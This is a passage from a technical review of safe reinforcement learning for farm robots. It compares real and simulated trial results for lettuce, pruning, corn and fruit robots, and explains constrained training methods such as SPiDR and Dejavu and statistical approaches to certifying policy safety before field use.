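The policy did best in the 8.7 m planting gap, which it crossed without a collision in 14 of 15 runs. An established laser-based system did so in 8 of 15, and the older camera-based system in 1 of 15. If the policy and the laser-based system were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 4% of the time.

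The camera-based system uses the same vision network as the policy, so the explanation must lie in how each one uses the network's output. The camera-based system reduces that output to three points, while the policy keeps all of it. The policy also uses a learned model to predict the results of its commands, and it compares 256 possible command sequences before the robot moves. When the team removed this planning, the robot did worse in the gap than with either established system.

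All 15 runs crossed the same gap, on one side of one row, so they provide little evidence about wider gaps or places where both rows are missing.

Tommaselli and colleagues also used the recorded data to assign each collision a main cause. Over all the trials, perception errors and blocked views caused 29 of their system's collisions and 70 of the camera-based system's. Despite its better perception, their system collided about as often as the camera-based one over whole rows.

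Mineiro and colleagues tested their row-following policy only in simulation and name field tests as future work. The corn trials suggest that the policy's perfect record on straight simulated rows may not reflect many of the difficulties of a real field.

### Plastic fruit and artificial leaves

Two other teams worked with artificial plants. One of them, Williams and Polydoros, ran training three times, and only one run produced a policy that could grasp a strawberry stem. They used that policy in physical trials on plastic fruit, where its success rate fell from 95% to 50% as they added unripe fruit. Because these results come from a single successful run, they don't show how reliably the method produces a good policy.

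The penalty for moving unripe fruit is small. Shifting the unripe berries by a total of 5 cm subtracts about 0.24 points per step, while gripping the right stem adds 8. Beyond about 40 cm, further movement adds almost nothing to the penalty. A small penalty makes some sense for a robot that has to push through a cluster. But the published results don't include how far the real arm moved the unripe fruit, so they can't show whether the penalty protected it. A separate controller, running 1,000 times a second, limits how hard the arm pushes, regardless of what the policy commands.

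The reward Subedi and colleagues used for their foliage-moving arm accounts for how much of the fruit is visible, the robot's collisions with itself, and unnecessary movement once the fruit is in view, but it includes no penalty for plant damage. In the physical trials, weak motors provided some protection because they often could not move the stem of the stiff, bushy plant.

When the team made a softer version of that plant, success rose to 67%, or 80% excluding a fruit position that the motors could not handle. The policy could evidently cope with the plant's shape when the stems were flexible. The team suggests stronger motors as one remedy, but on a living plant these could also snap a stem more easily. A stronger arm would need an explicit force limit to replace the one that the current motors impose by accident.

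The same team found that simulated images can be too crude for a policy that uses camera images directly. A version trained with flat textures and simple lighting behaved too erratically to use on the real arm. The corn policy, which receives only row maps, worked after training among plain cylinders. The realism needed in simulation therefore depends heavily on what the policy receives.

### How the success rates compare

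The last column gives the 95% range from the Wilson formula.

| Study and task | Success in simulation | Real trials | Real success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir and colleagues, reaching lettuce positions | 99.0% | 142 of 150 | 95% | 90–97% |
| The same team, lettuce in the basket | Not simulated | 108 of 144 | 75% | 67–81% |
| Bashir and colleagues, strawberries harvested | Not simulated | 281 strawberries | 84% | 80–88% |
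| Jain and colleagues, easier apple branches outdoors | 49.9% | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| The same team, easier cherry branches outdoors | 46.0% | 5 of 14 | 36% | 16–61% |
| The same team, easier apple branches in the laboratory | 49.9% | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| The same team, varied apple branches in the laboratory | 49.9% | 7 of 15 | 47% | 25–70% |
| Tommaselli and colleagues, crossing the gap | No figure | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70–99% |
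| The same team, whole flowering row without a collision | No figure | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0–24% |
| Williams and Polydoros, five unripe plastic berries | No exact figure | 15 of 30 | 50% | 33–67% |
| Subedi and colleagues, five artificial plants | 96.1% | 161 of 225 | 72% | 65–77% |

Only the foliage trials show a clear drop from simulation to reality. For pruning, every range except the one for easy laboratory branches includes the simulated rate. The outdoor pruning trials are therefore too small to show whether the policy performed better or worse than in simulation.

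The lettuce robot's arm reached 95% of its target positions, but the robot delivered only 75% of the lettuces to the basket. A buyer who saw only the first figure would overestimate how well it harvests.

### Why a robot can do better outdoors than in simulation

The pruning policy succeeded on 10 of 14 outdoor apple branches (71%), compared with 49.9% of simulated ones. The difference could be due to chance. If the true outdoor success rate were 49.9%, the robot would succeed on 10 or more of 14 branches about 9% of the time.

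Easier targets probably explain more of the difference. The simulated tests covered positions and branch angles evenly, including awkward ones, while the outdoor branches were mostly exposed and within easy reach. In the laboratory, the same robot working on the same tree succeeded on 90% of easy branches and 47% of varied ones. The second figure is close to the simulated rate.

The simulator was also harsher than an orchard in one respect, because its branches are rigid and real ones bend. Jain and colleagues note that an arm can often push real branches aside safely, so a touch that blocks the simulated arm may do no harm outdoors. This may help explain why only 2 of the 38 real runs with easier branches ended in a collision, compared with about a quarter of the simulated runs. The simulated collision rate is therefore a poor predictor of real damage and could be too high or too low.

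The real robot also had more time, up to 80 seconds per branch compared with 50 in simulation. In simulation, about 97% of runs brought the cutter close enough, but only about half met each requirement for its angle. Outdoors, two distance sensors and the operator's judgement determined when the branch was in position, which may have been a more lenient test.

The lettuce arm was more accurate in reality than in simulation for similar reasons. More than three quarters of its simulated runs ended over 29 mm from the target and would have failed the 20 mm test used for the real arm. But a simulated run could end as soon as the tool had briefly stayed within 45 mm of the target. On the real arm, the team added a fixed, predetermined position correction, and the control program kept aiming to get within 2 mm of the target.

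The arm tested on plastic strawberries also did better in reality than in simulation when there was one unripe berry or none. It had always trained with at least one unripe berry, so the easiest real task, with none, was outside its training conditions. Williams and Polydoros do not explain why the arm did better in reality.

A higher success rate in the field than in simulation is weak evidence that the simulator is conservative enough to provide a safety margin. Developers could claim such a margin only if both tests used the same targets, time limits and definition of success.

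### Success, damage, collisions and human help

A robot can complete its task while damaging the crop, and it can collide without damaging anything. It can also appear to work alone because a person keeps rescuing it. The three most detailed trials on living plants recorded these outcomes very unevenly:

| Real trial | Task success | Crop damage | Collisions | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
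| Lettuce, 144 greenhouse attempts | 108 in the basket | 16 cut heads not delivered; no figure for neighbouring plants | No figure | No figure |
| Pruning, 38 runs on easier branches | 24 branches in the cutter | No figure | 2, including any that the operator prevented | Operator stopped runs before expected collisions |
| Corn, 12 flowering rows | No row without a collision | No figure | 61 | 61 resets to the middle of the row |

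The missing figures could hide a real problem. If the lettuce arm had kept to a safe path as often in the greenhouse as in simulation, about 11 of its 144 approaches would have dipped too low, perhaps into a channel or a neighbouring plant, without changing the harvest figures.

In the corn trials, the number of human interventions matters more than the success rate in the gap. A hectare of corn with rows 0.75 m apart has about 13 km of row. At the flowering-stage rate, the robot would collide about 900 times per hectare, and somebody would have to put it back each time. Some collisions would only brush a leaf and others might break a stalk, but the team did not record which.

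None of these three trials tested how the robot responds to a person. In the orchard trial, the operator could stop the arm for any reason, including when a bystander came too close. A farm that runs the robot unattended loses that protection.

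## How can safety be made a constraint on training?

In the farm trials above, harm mostly only lowered the score. Constrained training instead sets a limit on harm. At first this limit holds only in the simulator, so newer methods add caution, which may help it hold in the field too.

### How a policy trades a penalty away

Suppose a row robot earns 1 point per metre and loses 10 points per collision. At 1 m/s it covers 3,600 m in an hour and collides 20 times, for a score of 3,400. At 0.5 m/s it covers 1,800 m with one collision and scores 1,790. Training will therefore favour the fast policy, despite its 19 extra collisions.

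The slow policy scores higher only if the penalty per collision is more than 1,800 ÷ 19, or about 95 points. Developers could set the penalty at 100. But if they later double the reward per metre, perhaps because the robot moves too slowly in easy rows, the break-even penalty also doubles. With the penalty still at 100, the robot goes back to 20 collisions an hour. In the pruning project, one successful run earned enough points to offset 30 collisions with posts or trunks.

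A limit of two collisions an hour doesn't depend on how many points a metre is worth.

### Raising the price until the robot meets the limit

The usual way to train under a limit still puts a price on harm, but an algorithm sets the price. The policy maximises:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

J is the policy's average reward, C is its average safety cost and d is the limit. The price λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

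$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size α sets how fast the price moves. Harm above the limit raises the price, and harm below it lowers the price.

In the row robot example, suppose the limit is 2 collisions an hour, α = 1 and the penalty per collision starts at 10. The fast policy exceeds the limit by 18, so the penalty rises by 18 each round until it reaches 100, where the slow policy scores higher. The slow policy is one collision below the limit, so the penalty then falls by 1 each round. At 94, the fast policy scores higher for one round and the penalty jumps to 112. After that, the fast policy is selected once every 19 rounds. The average over each 19-round cycle is exactly 2 collisions an hour, but if developers stop training in a round when the fast policy is selected, they will copy a policy with 20 collisions an hour onto the robot.

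A neural network changes more gradually than this, so the swings are usually milder. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) uses a penalty weight that also responds to how quickly the violation is changing, which can damp the swings further. As and colleagues mostly use CRPO, which has no penalty weight. When the estimated harm is above the limit, CRPO changes the policy only to reduce harm, and otherwise only to raise the reward.

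All of these methods enforce the limit in the simulator they train in. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes a drone policy trained under an obstacle constraint. In its training simulator, the policy's deepest cut into an obstacle averaged 0.1 mm per flight. In a more detailed simulator, the average was 18.8 mm and the worst case was 97.1 mm. The paper suggests training with slightly enlarged obstacles to compensate for the difference. The physical drone flew ten of the 100 test cases without cutting into any obstacles, which is encouraging, but ten clean flights are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

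### Demanding safety in every model

A robust CMDP replaces the single simulator with a stated set of models, P, and requires the policy to meet the limit in every one:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{p \in P} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in P} C_p(\pi) \le d$$

A safety constraint based only on the tractor's worst simulated field would catch a tractor that stops for a person in 99 fields but hits them every time in the hundredth.

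The difficulty is finding the worst model. Five uncertain properties with ten possible values each give 100,000 models, and the worst one can change whenever the policy does. According to As and colleagues, the worst model for reward may also differ from the worst for safety. Deep, soft soil might be worst for a row robot's progress, while wet grass on a slope might be worst for its braking, so training has to guard against both. Their paper describes two algorithms from 2024 that come with proofs, but robust methods typically require developers to rebuild their training software, which is one reason few use them.

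The set can also include a world in which no policy can meet the safety limit. For example, if a robot slides on a wet 15° slope even with its wheels locked, no policy can satisfy a strict limit on sliding. The developers have to remove that case from the set, and someone then has to keep the real robot off that slope when it is wet.

Even when the problem is solvable, the resulting policy tends to be overly cautious, because the least likely model in the set counts as much as the most likely one. An overly cautious policy can still be unsafe. Han and Feng tested a robust method trained against worst-case sensing errors. When they also changed the physics, its safety cost on a navigation task was 24.1 against a limit of 10, and it earned less reward than any other method in the comparison.

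*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* addresses transfer to an environment with different physics. Earlier work made transfer safe only if the safety-related physics stayed the same. This method first makes the agent robust in the training environment. Its proof that the agent stays safe in the new environment also depends on stated assumptions.

### SPiDR: charging for disagreement

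As and colleagues designed SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", to get some of this protection without searching for the worst case. It keeps ordinary domain randomisation and adds a charge for entering situations in which the simulators disagree:

1. Draw a batch of simulators with different friction, mass and so on, and let the policy act in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to several more simulators and have each predict the next state.
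3. Measure how far apart the predictions are.
4. Multiply this disagreement by a weight and add it to the safety cost of the step.
5. Train the policy with any CMDP method, using the increased cost and the original limit.

The increased cost is:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \beta \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\big(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\big)$$

Here c is the ordinary safety cost of action a in state s, and β is the weight. Each s<sub>i,j</sub> is simulator i's prediction of one number in the next state, such as the speed. Var is the variance across the n simulators.

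Suppose a tractor is moving at 3 m/s, and three simulators have friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the tractor brakes as hard as it can for half a second, the simulators predict speeds of 2.02, 1.04 and 0.06 m/s, with a variance of 0.64. If it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the ground has enough grip in all three simulators, so they all predict 2.5 m/s and the variance is zero. Only hard braking uses up the safety budget, so the policy has an incentive to slow down early, even without an explicit rule about wet ground.

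The formula adds variances of quantities in different units, so the choice of units affects the sum. Measuring a position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million.

The extra computation is modest. In three simulated tasks, eight predictions per step were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and even 32 slowed training only slightly.

### What SPiDR achieved

The team tested SPiDR on the remote-controlled race car and four-legged robot that had exceeded their safety limits with ordinary domain randomisation. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the walking robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. Its safety cost was its kinetic energy in each collision, plus 1 for every step outside the arena. The walking robot had to follow speed commands, and its safety cost was 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of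 its range.

SPiDR met the limit on both machines. The more cautious car also performed better, because it drove more slowly and stopped overshooting the target. The walking robot completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, another robust method, it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU had trained in a single simulator without randomisation, so its failure is weak evidence against robust methods in general.

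A much simpler approach is to train with a stricter safety limit than the deployed robot must meet. On the real car, this failed even with a training limit of zero, because the algorithm never found a policy that met it. A stricter limit also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, even in situations the simulator gets right, according to As and colleagues. The enlarged obstacles in the drone paper have the same weakness, although they are far easier to implement.

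The team also ran six simulated tasks whose test conditions differed from training. In one, they kept the friction under a running four-legged robot fixed during training, then lowered it by up to 0.95 for the test. SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, which neither ordinary randomisation nor training in a single simulator did.

Other teams reported slightly weaker results for SPiDR. Tangri and Calliess found it safe on three further benchmarks, but with less reward than their own method. In Han and Feng's navigation task, its average cost was 11.2, above the limit of 10.

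The success depends partly on the weight β, which the team adjusted on the real robots. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the first real run is safe and later adjustments only improve performance. But developers have to judge whether the value is large enough before that run. A wrong guess only dents a toy car, but testing a tractor this way would require a closed field and dummies in place of people.

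### When every simulator is wrong in the same way

In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues prove that the policy is safe in the real world if the added penalty is at least as large as the extra harm that the simulator's errors could cause. The true mismatch between simulator and reality is unknown, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead.

This can fail on mud. Suppose every simulator has firm ground and they differ only in friction and mass. A robot drives at 1 m/s, and every simulator predicts that it will move 5 cm in the next 0.05 seconds. On real mud, its wheels slip by 60% and it moves 2 cm. The true error is 3 cm, but the disagreement between simulators is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever its weight. With γ = 0.99 and a cost that changes by at most 0.1 per metre, the proof requires a penalty of about 0.3 for that step.

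The theory excludes this case by assuming that the real world is close to the average of the simulators and that the simulators disagree by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Because real systems are noisy, As and colleagues consider the second assumption mild. Noise would satisfy it, but noise that is the same on mud and on firm ground would not steer the policy away from mud.

One of the team's results seems to contradict this. They trained a simulated race car without modelling tyre forces, then tested it in a simulator that included them. Only SPiDR stayed within the limit. Ordinary randomisation remained unsafe even when the team quadrupled the range of throttle strengths. SPiDR probably succeeded because the training simulators' predictions differed most at high speed, which is also when tyre forces matter most, so the penalty on those differences slowed the car enough to protect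 it from the missing forces too. A farm robot can't rely on the same coincidence, because it can sink even at walking pace.

Developers could make SPiDR more likely to work by combining different kinds of ground model instead of varying the parameters of one. A crude mud model may get the depth badly wrong, but its predictions may still differ from those of the firm-ground models, and SPiDR requires only that difference. Developers would still have to anticipate mud in order to include a model of it.

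### Adjusting caution to the field

SPiDR's level of caution is fixed when training ends, so a robot trained for slippery ground stays just as cautious when the ground is dry. Han and Feng's method, published in May 2026, estimates the current conditions and reduces caution as the estimate becomes more certain.

An encoder network condenses the robot's recent experience into a short list of numbers that describes the conditions. The policy receives this list along with its usual inputs, so it can brake late on dry ground and early on wet ground even if the two look identical on camera. Han and Feng prove that when two fields require different actions, a policy without such information must perform worse than necessary in at least one of them.

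A second network predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, and the robot can choose how much of that range to consider. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of a cost of 0 and a 20% chance of a cost of 30. Its average cost is 6, below a limit of 10. If the robot counts only the worse half of the outcomes, the average is 12, so it adjusts the action. The robot concentrates on the worst outcomes early on and includes more of the good ones as its estimate of the conditions improves.

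Han and Feng compared five methods in simulation on two tasks, navigating among hazards and driving behind a human-driven car, with 64 new environments per task. During training, every method had kept its average navigation cost below 10.

| Method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |
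| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Robust to sensing errors | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 50 | 16.8 | 365 |

Domain randomisation did worse than a single simulator on navigation safety, so varying the training world doesn't automatically make a policy safer. SPiDR's excess of 1.2 may be due to chance, since it is smaller than the standard deviation of its results (1.65). In some runs, SPiDR's reward was low because the robot avoided the hazards by stopping altogether. The driving rewards varied so much that their ranking means little.

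Without the extra caution at the start, the navigation cost began above the limit and came down only as the robot gathered data. But the safety theorem doesn't cover that early period. It shows that a safe level of caution exists once the robot has collected enough real experience, but doesn't specify how much is enough. Until then, the robot relies on settings that the developers calibrated in simulation.

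The method also assumes that real conditions stay constant and within the training range. Han and Feng leave changing conditions to future work, giving the example of a sudden shift from dry to icy pavement. A farm robot could face a similar change at the end of every row, when it moves from a gravel track to wet clay. It would enter the clay with its caution already relaxed and an estimate based mostly on gravel.

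The robot also has to measure harm as it happens, because the encoder's inputs include the safety cost. This is difficult for harms such as a seedling crushed behind the wheel, though a joint near its limit is easy to detect.

### Learning on the real machine within the limit

If training continues in the field, every intermediate version of the policy has to be safe, because any violation happens on a real farm. Mestres and colleagues note that constrained methods generally don't ensure the safety of intermediate policies.

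*SafeAPT* (2022) trains a large collection of different policies in simulation and doesn't change their weights on the real robot. The robot tries one policy, records its reward and a safety score, and uses the results to update its predictions for the others. It then picks the next policy that looks both promising and safe. These predictions can still be wrong, so the robot may run an unsafe policy before the error is discovered.

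Mestres and colleagues change the policy's weights using an update rule that keeps the policy within a safety bound with high probability. If the initial policy is safe, the bound holds throughout training, and if it isn't, the violation shrinks to the permitted level. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. Those trials are evidence that the policies transfer, but they did not test safe learning on the physical machines.

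In Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, an older, safe policy does the work while a new one is trained in a simulator. The new policy takes over only after it passes a test on the older policy's data, and then the cycle repeats.

Small risks add up over repeated updates just as they do over repeated runs, so Dejavu gives the whole sequence a single risk budget. In the simplest version, the first test gets 1/2 of the budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12, and so on. These shares never add up to more than the whole budget, however many updates follow. To waste less of the budget, Dejavu passes a successful test's share on to later tests.

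In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy, meaning one whose average cost is above the limit, was therefore at most 10%.

The team ran three simulated tasks 20 times each, using a second simulator in place of the real system. Dejavu kept its guarantee in all three tasks. CPO, a standard constrained method that learned directly on the "real" system, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit. An older method with a similar test was safe but hardly improved.

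Dejavu needs a lot of data, which Tangri and Calliess name as its main limitation. Two of the tasks allowed 10 million steps on the "real" system. A farm robot that makes 20 decisions a second would have to drive for about 139 hours to take that many steps, and the crop would change during that time.

### What a farm user would have to specify

Designers have to define the safety cost first, and adding all harms into one number is a mistake. If crushing a plant adds 1 to the cost and touching a person adds 100, a policy can stay within its limit by sparing 100 plants and hitting one person. The constraint then allows the same kind of trade-off as a penalty subtracted from the reward. Harm to people needs its own cost, limit and multiplier.

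Severity is harder to express. The race car's cost rises with kinetic energy, which suits a car that bumps into obstacles. A 5-tonne loader moving at 0.1 m/s has only 25 joules of kinetic energy, but it can still crush someone against a wall.

The limit also needs to be translated into practical terms. Suppose the cost is 1 for every step in which the robot moves within 3 m of a person, and the discounted limit is 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and the cost spread evenly over time, the robot may move that close to a person for up to 0.1% of its time, or 3.6 seconds an hour. A farmer can judge whether that is acceptable more easily than whether a discounted limit of 0.1 is, since the latter probably means little to them.

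The user also has to specify the range of soils, slopes, loads and weather that the simulators should cover, since the guarantee doesn't apply outside that range. For SPiDR, someone must choose the first penalty weight and a safe place to test it. Dejavu requires a policy that is already safe, which might be a slow conventional row follower.

The tests described here were run on a toy-sized car, walking robots and small drones, or in simulation, and none used a farm robot. The lettuce arm would be a sensible first farm robot to try, because its developers already have a definition of an unsafe path. They could limit the share of unsafe paths to, say, 5%, instead of adjusting the reward until the share looks acceptable.

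## How can a policy be tested before it is trusted in the field?

Constrained training produces a policy that should be safe, but developers still have to check it. The simplest check is to run it many times in the field and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but rare ones take so many runs to count that developers look for ways to use simulated runs or old field data as well.

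### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If that chance is large, a policy this bad could easily pass by luck, so developers choose n to keep it at or below a small number δ:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At the usual 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 299 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. The last column of the table is based on an assumed ten minutes per run, including the reset.

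| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure | Field time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 500 hours |

The bottom row would take 50 days at ten hours a day, and the corn would change a lot in that time.

Developers have to choose the number of runs and permitted failures before they begin. A team that restarts its count after every failure will eventually get 299 clean runs, even from a bad policy. Testing many policies causes a similar problem. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, so if a team tests 14 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. If the team repairs a policy after a failure, the earlier clean runs don't count for the repaired version.

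### One field on one day

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is hard to arrange on a farm. Thirty runs in one field on one day share the same soil moisture, crop and probably dirt on the lens. If the day's conditions alone determine whether the robot fails, 300 runs over ten days amount to only ten independent trials.

The truth usually lies somewhere in between. Statisticians have a rough correction for grouped data:

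$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Here m is the number of runs per day and r is the correlation between runs on the same day. With 30 runs a day and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 runs are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, which support a failure rate below 3.8%. Five runs a day on 60 days would be equivalent to about 214 and support a rate below 1.4%. Nobody can estimate r from a record with no failures, because it doesn't show whether failures cluster. The safest plan is to spread the runs over as many days, fields and machines as the budget allows.

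Testing in simulation avoids the cost of real runs, but it may understate the risk. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) makes both points and proposes a compromise in which developers prove that the remaining risk is below a stated threshold, then keep lowering the threshold. The methods below are attempts to do this with fewer real runs.

### Certifying a region in simulation

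Statistical model checking applies the clean-run formula to simulated runs. A program picks a starting state and some disturbances at random, simulates the run, checks whether the policy broke a limit, and repeats. The result covers a declared region of starting states. For a row robot, that region might be every position within 10 cm of the middle of the row and every heading within 5° of straight ahead.

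Developers usually do this after training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, made it part of training:

1. Use a simplified linear model of the robot to find a small region in which a simple controller is provably safe.
2. Train a neural network on representative situations from that region.
3. Test the network on new random situations. Add any in which it fails to the training set, train again and restart the test.
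4. Once the network passes, enlarge the region slightly in one direction and repeat. If no network passes in the larger region, return to the last one that did and try another direction.

Passing the test establishes with 99% confidence that the network fails in at most 1% of situations drawn from the region. By the formula above, this requires 459 runs without a failure. Breaking a safety limit counts as a failure, and so does earning much less reward than promised.

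The team tried the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the provably safe one for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart's region has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has twelve, so if these figures are volumes, both regions grew by about the same amount in each direction, an average of about 57%.

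Four standard reinforcement learning methods failed the test. Even in the small starting regions, their policies broke safety limits in 2.6–13.7% of cart-pole situations and 5.3–47.6% of quadrotor situations. The worst quadrotor policy came from a method that penalizes harm with a Lagrange multiplier. All four methods had reached similar rewards by the end of training, so their learning curves did not reveal these failures.

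Both kinds of policy that Curcio and colleagues trained also worked on real machines, including in the wind from a powerful fan. The linear controller failed on the quadrotor in that wind. In still air, the cart policy trained with sensor and command noise settled within 1.7 seconds, while the linear controller took about 19 to 20 seconds.

But some policies that passed in simulation did not transfer. Curcio and colleagues went back to networks from the first stage, which had passed the same test in the small region. The cart network trained without noise could not stabilise the pole, and neither quadrotor network completed a course in a more detailed simulator. The course may have taken the quadrotor outside its small region. They conclude that the size of the certified region is a useful sign of readiness, which seems right. Still, a 1% certificate from one simulator does not apply to another,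 let alone to a field, and they leave a tighter link to real-world guarantees to future work.

The 1% is also an average over the region, so all the failures could come from one small part of it, such as starts with the robot pointing downhill.

### Measuring the gap and adding it to the simulator

A simulated test means more if the simulator includes an honest allowance for its own errors. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the allowance on the real robot. They put the robot in a random state, gave it a random command, and compared where it ended up with where a simple model said it would be. After N such comparisons, they took the largest error:

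$$\Lambda_N = \max_{i \le N}\; \big\lVert x_i^{\text{real}} - x_i^{\text{model}} \big\rVert$$

The clean-run formula applies here too, with a "failure" now meaning an error larger than Λ<sub>N</sub>. On small wheeled robots, 600 comparisons gave 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of further errors would be smaller than this. With 100 comparisons on a four-legged robot, the share was at least 97%. A further 1,800 comparisons, collected later on the wheeled robots, were consistent with the first bound.

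Next, they pushed the simulated robot by a random amount up to Λ<sub>N</sub> at every step and tested the controller in this harsher simulator. Three hundred runs were enough to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of runs in that simulator would be safe. On the real machines, all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one succeeded without further tuning. Those real-world runs alone are compatible with failure rates as high as 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

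The 99% figure applies to the harsher simulator and doesn't carry over directly to the real robot, because the 99.5% bound covers only a single step. The tests allowed up to 200 steps per run, and if errors are independent, the chance that all 200 stay within the bound is only 37%. An error beyond the bound won't usually cause a crash, but the simulated test no longer covers that run. Establishing a bound that holds throughout 99% of runs would take about 60,000 comparisons.

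The comparisons also have to be independent, so Akella and colleagues drove the robot to a new random position before each one and let the random command run for a while afterwards. This is easy on a laboratory floor, but a tractor driving to 600 random positions would flatten a lot of crop. A farm team would probably have to sample along rows the machine was already driving, which gives fewer independent comparisons per hour.

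The sim-to-real gap measured in one field doesn't apply to another. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), an earlier version of the method gave different gaps in different environments. If the gap is larger on wet clay than on dry soil, the dry-soil tests don't cover wet clay, and developers can find this out only by measuring on wet clay.

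Using a single number for the gap also applies the same safety margin everywhere. A tractor may follow its model closely on a straight row but poorly in a tight turn, and the straight row then gets the margin needed for the worst turn. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the gap vary with the robot's state and command. It also accounts for randomness. An earlier method left out the simulator's random noise, so a controller built with that method collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point.

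Their bound is harder to compute because it needs samples close to every possible state, and the number of samples grows steeply with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, three variables need 1,000 sampled states and six need a million. So far Sangeerth and colleagues have compared a simple model only with a more detailed simulator. They assume this simulator is close to reality, but most of the difficulty on a farm is in knowing whether it is.

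### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Another approach is to accept that the simulator is wrong, and use a few real trials to correct its average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. Its simplest estimate is:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

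The first term is the average score f in N simulated trials. The second is a correction from n pairs, each with a real trial scored y and a simulation of the same situation. Suppose a row robot completes 93% of 5,000 simulated rows. The team also rebuilds 60 real rows in the simulator. The robot completes 90% of these in simulation and 80% in reality. The correction is −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 83%.

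The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the correction removes the simulator's bias. The simulator affects only the precision of the estimate, which is better when the simulator's error varies less from run to run. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) points out that the ideal simulator for this method has a constant error, which need not be small. A simulator that is always ten points too optimistic is more useful here than one that is right on average but wrong about individual rows.

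Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that moved about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time and 90% confidence:

| Correlation between paired real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | Over 25% |
| 0.59 | Over 20% |
| About −0.05 | None |

When the correlation was 0.72, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 to 16.0 percentage points. Adding more soon stopped helping because the small number of pairs limits the correction's precision.

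The one-quarter saving is useful, but an interval 16 points wide is still too wide to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one. Rare harm also provides little data for correction. If a robot hits something in one run out of 1,000, the 60 real trials will probably include no collisions, so they can't show whether the simulator predicts collisions.

Pairing real tests with matching simulated ones is another obstacle. A team can scan a toy tomato and copy its position, but copying a row of corn, with every leaf and clod, is much harder. *Sim2Val* (2025) also relies on pairs, from driving and four-legged robots, and gains precision only if simulated results predict real ones.

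*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a trial's result from a description of the situation. The training data can come from simulations, older policies or other locations, and need not be paired. Real trials of the current policy are then used to correct the network's average prediction. On driving and robot arm tasks, this cut the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, so at best 62 real trials gave the precision that would otherwise take 100.

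This suits farming better, since a manufacturer may have years of records from other farms. These records can have any amount of bias, because they only train the predictor. But the trials that correct the predictor must come from the fields where the robot will work, and developers can't reuse trials that trained it. The method from Luo and colleagues also requires descriptions of many more situations from the same fields, but these don't need test results. Someone could collect them by driving a camera down the rows.

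### Dejavu: testing a new policy on an old policy's runs

In all the real trials so far, somebody has had to let the new policy drive to find out whether it is safe. Dejavu, Tangri and Calliess's method, avoids this by testing the new policy on data from an older, safe policy. The test applies to one finished policy, whereas As and colleagues' guarantee for SPiDR comes from how the policy was trained.

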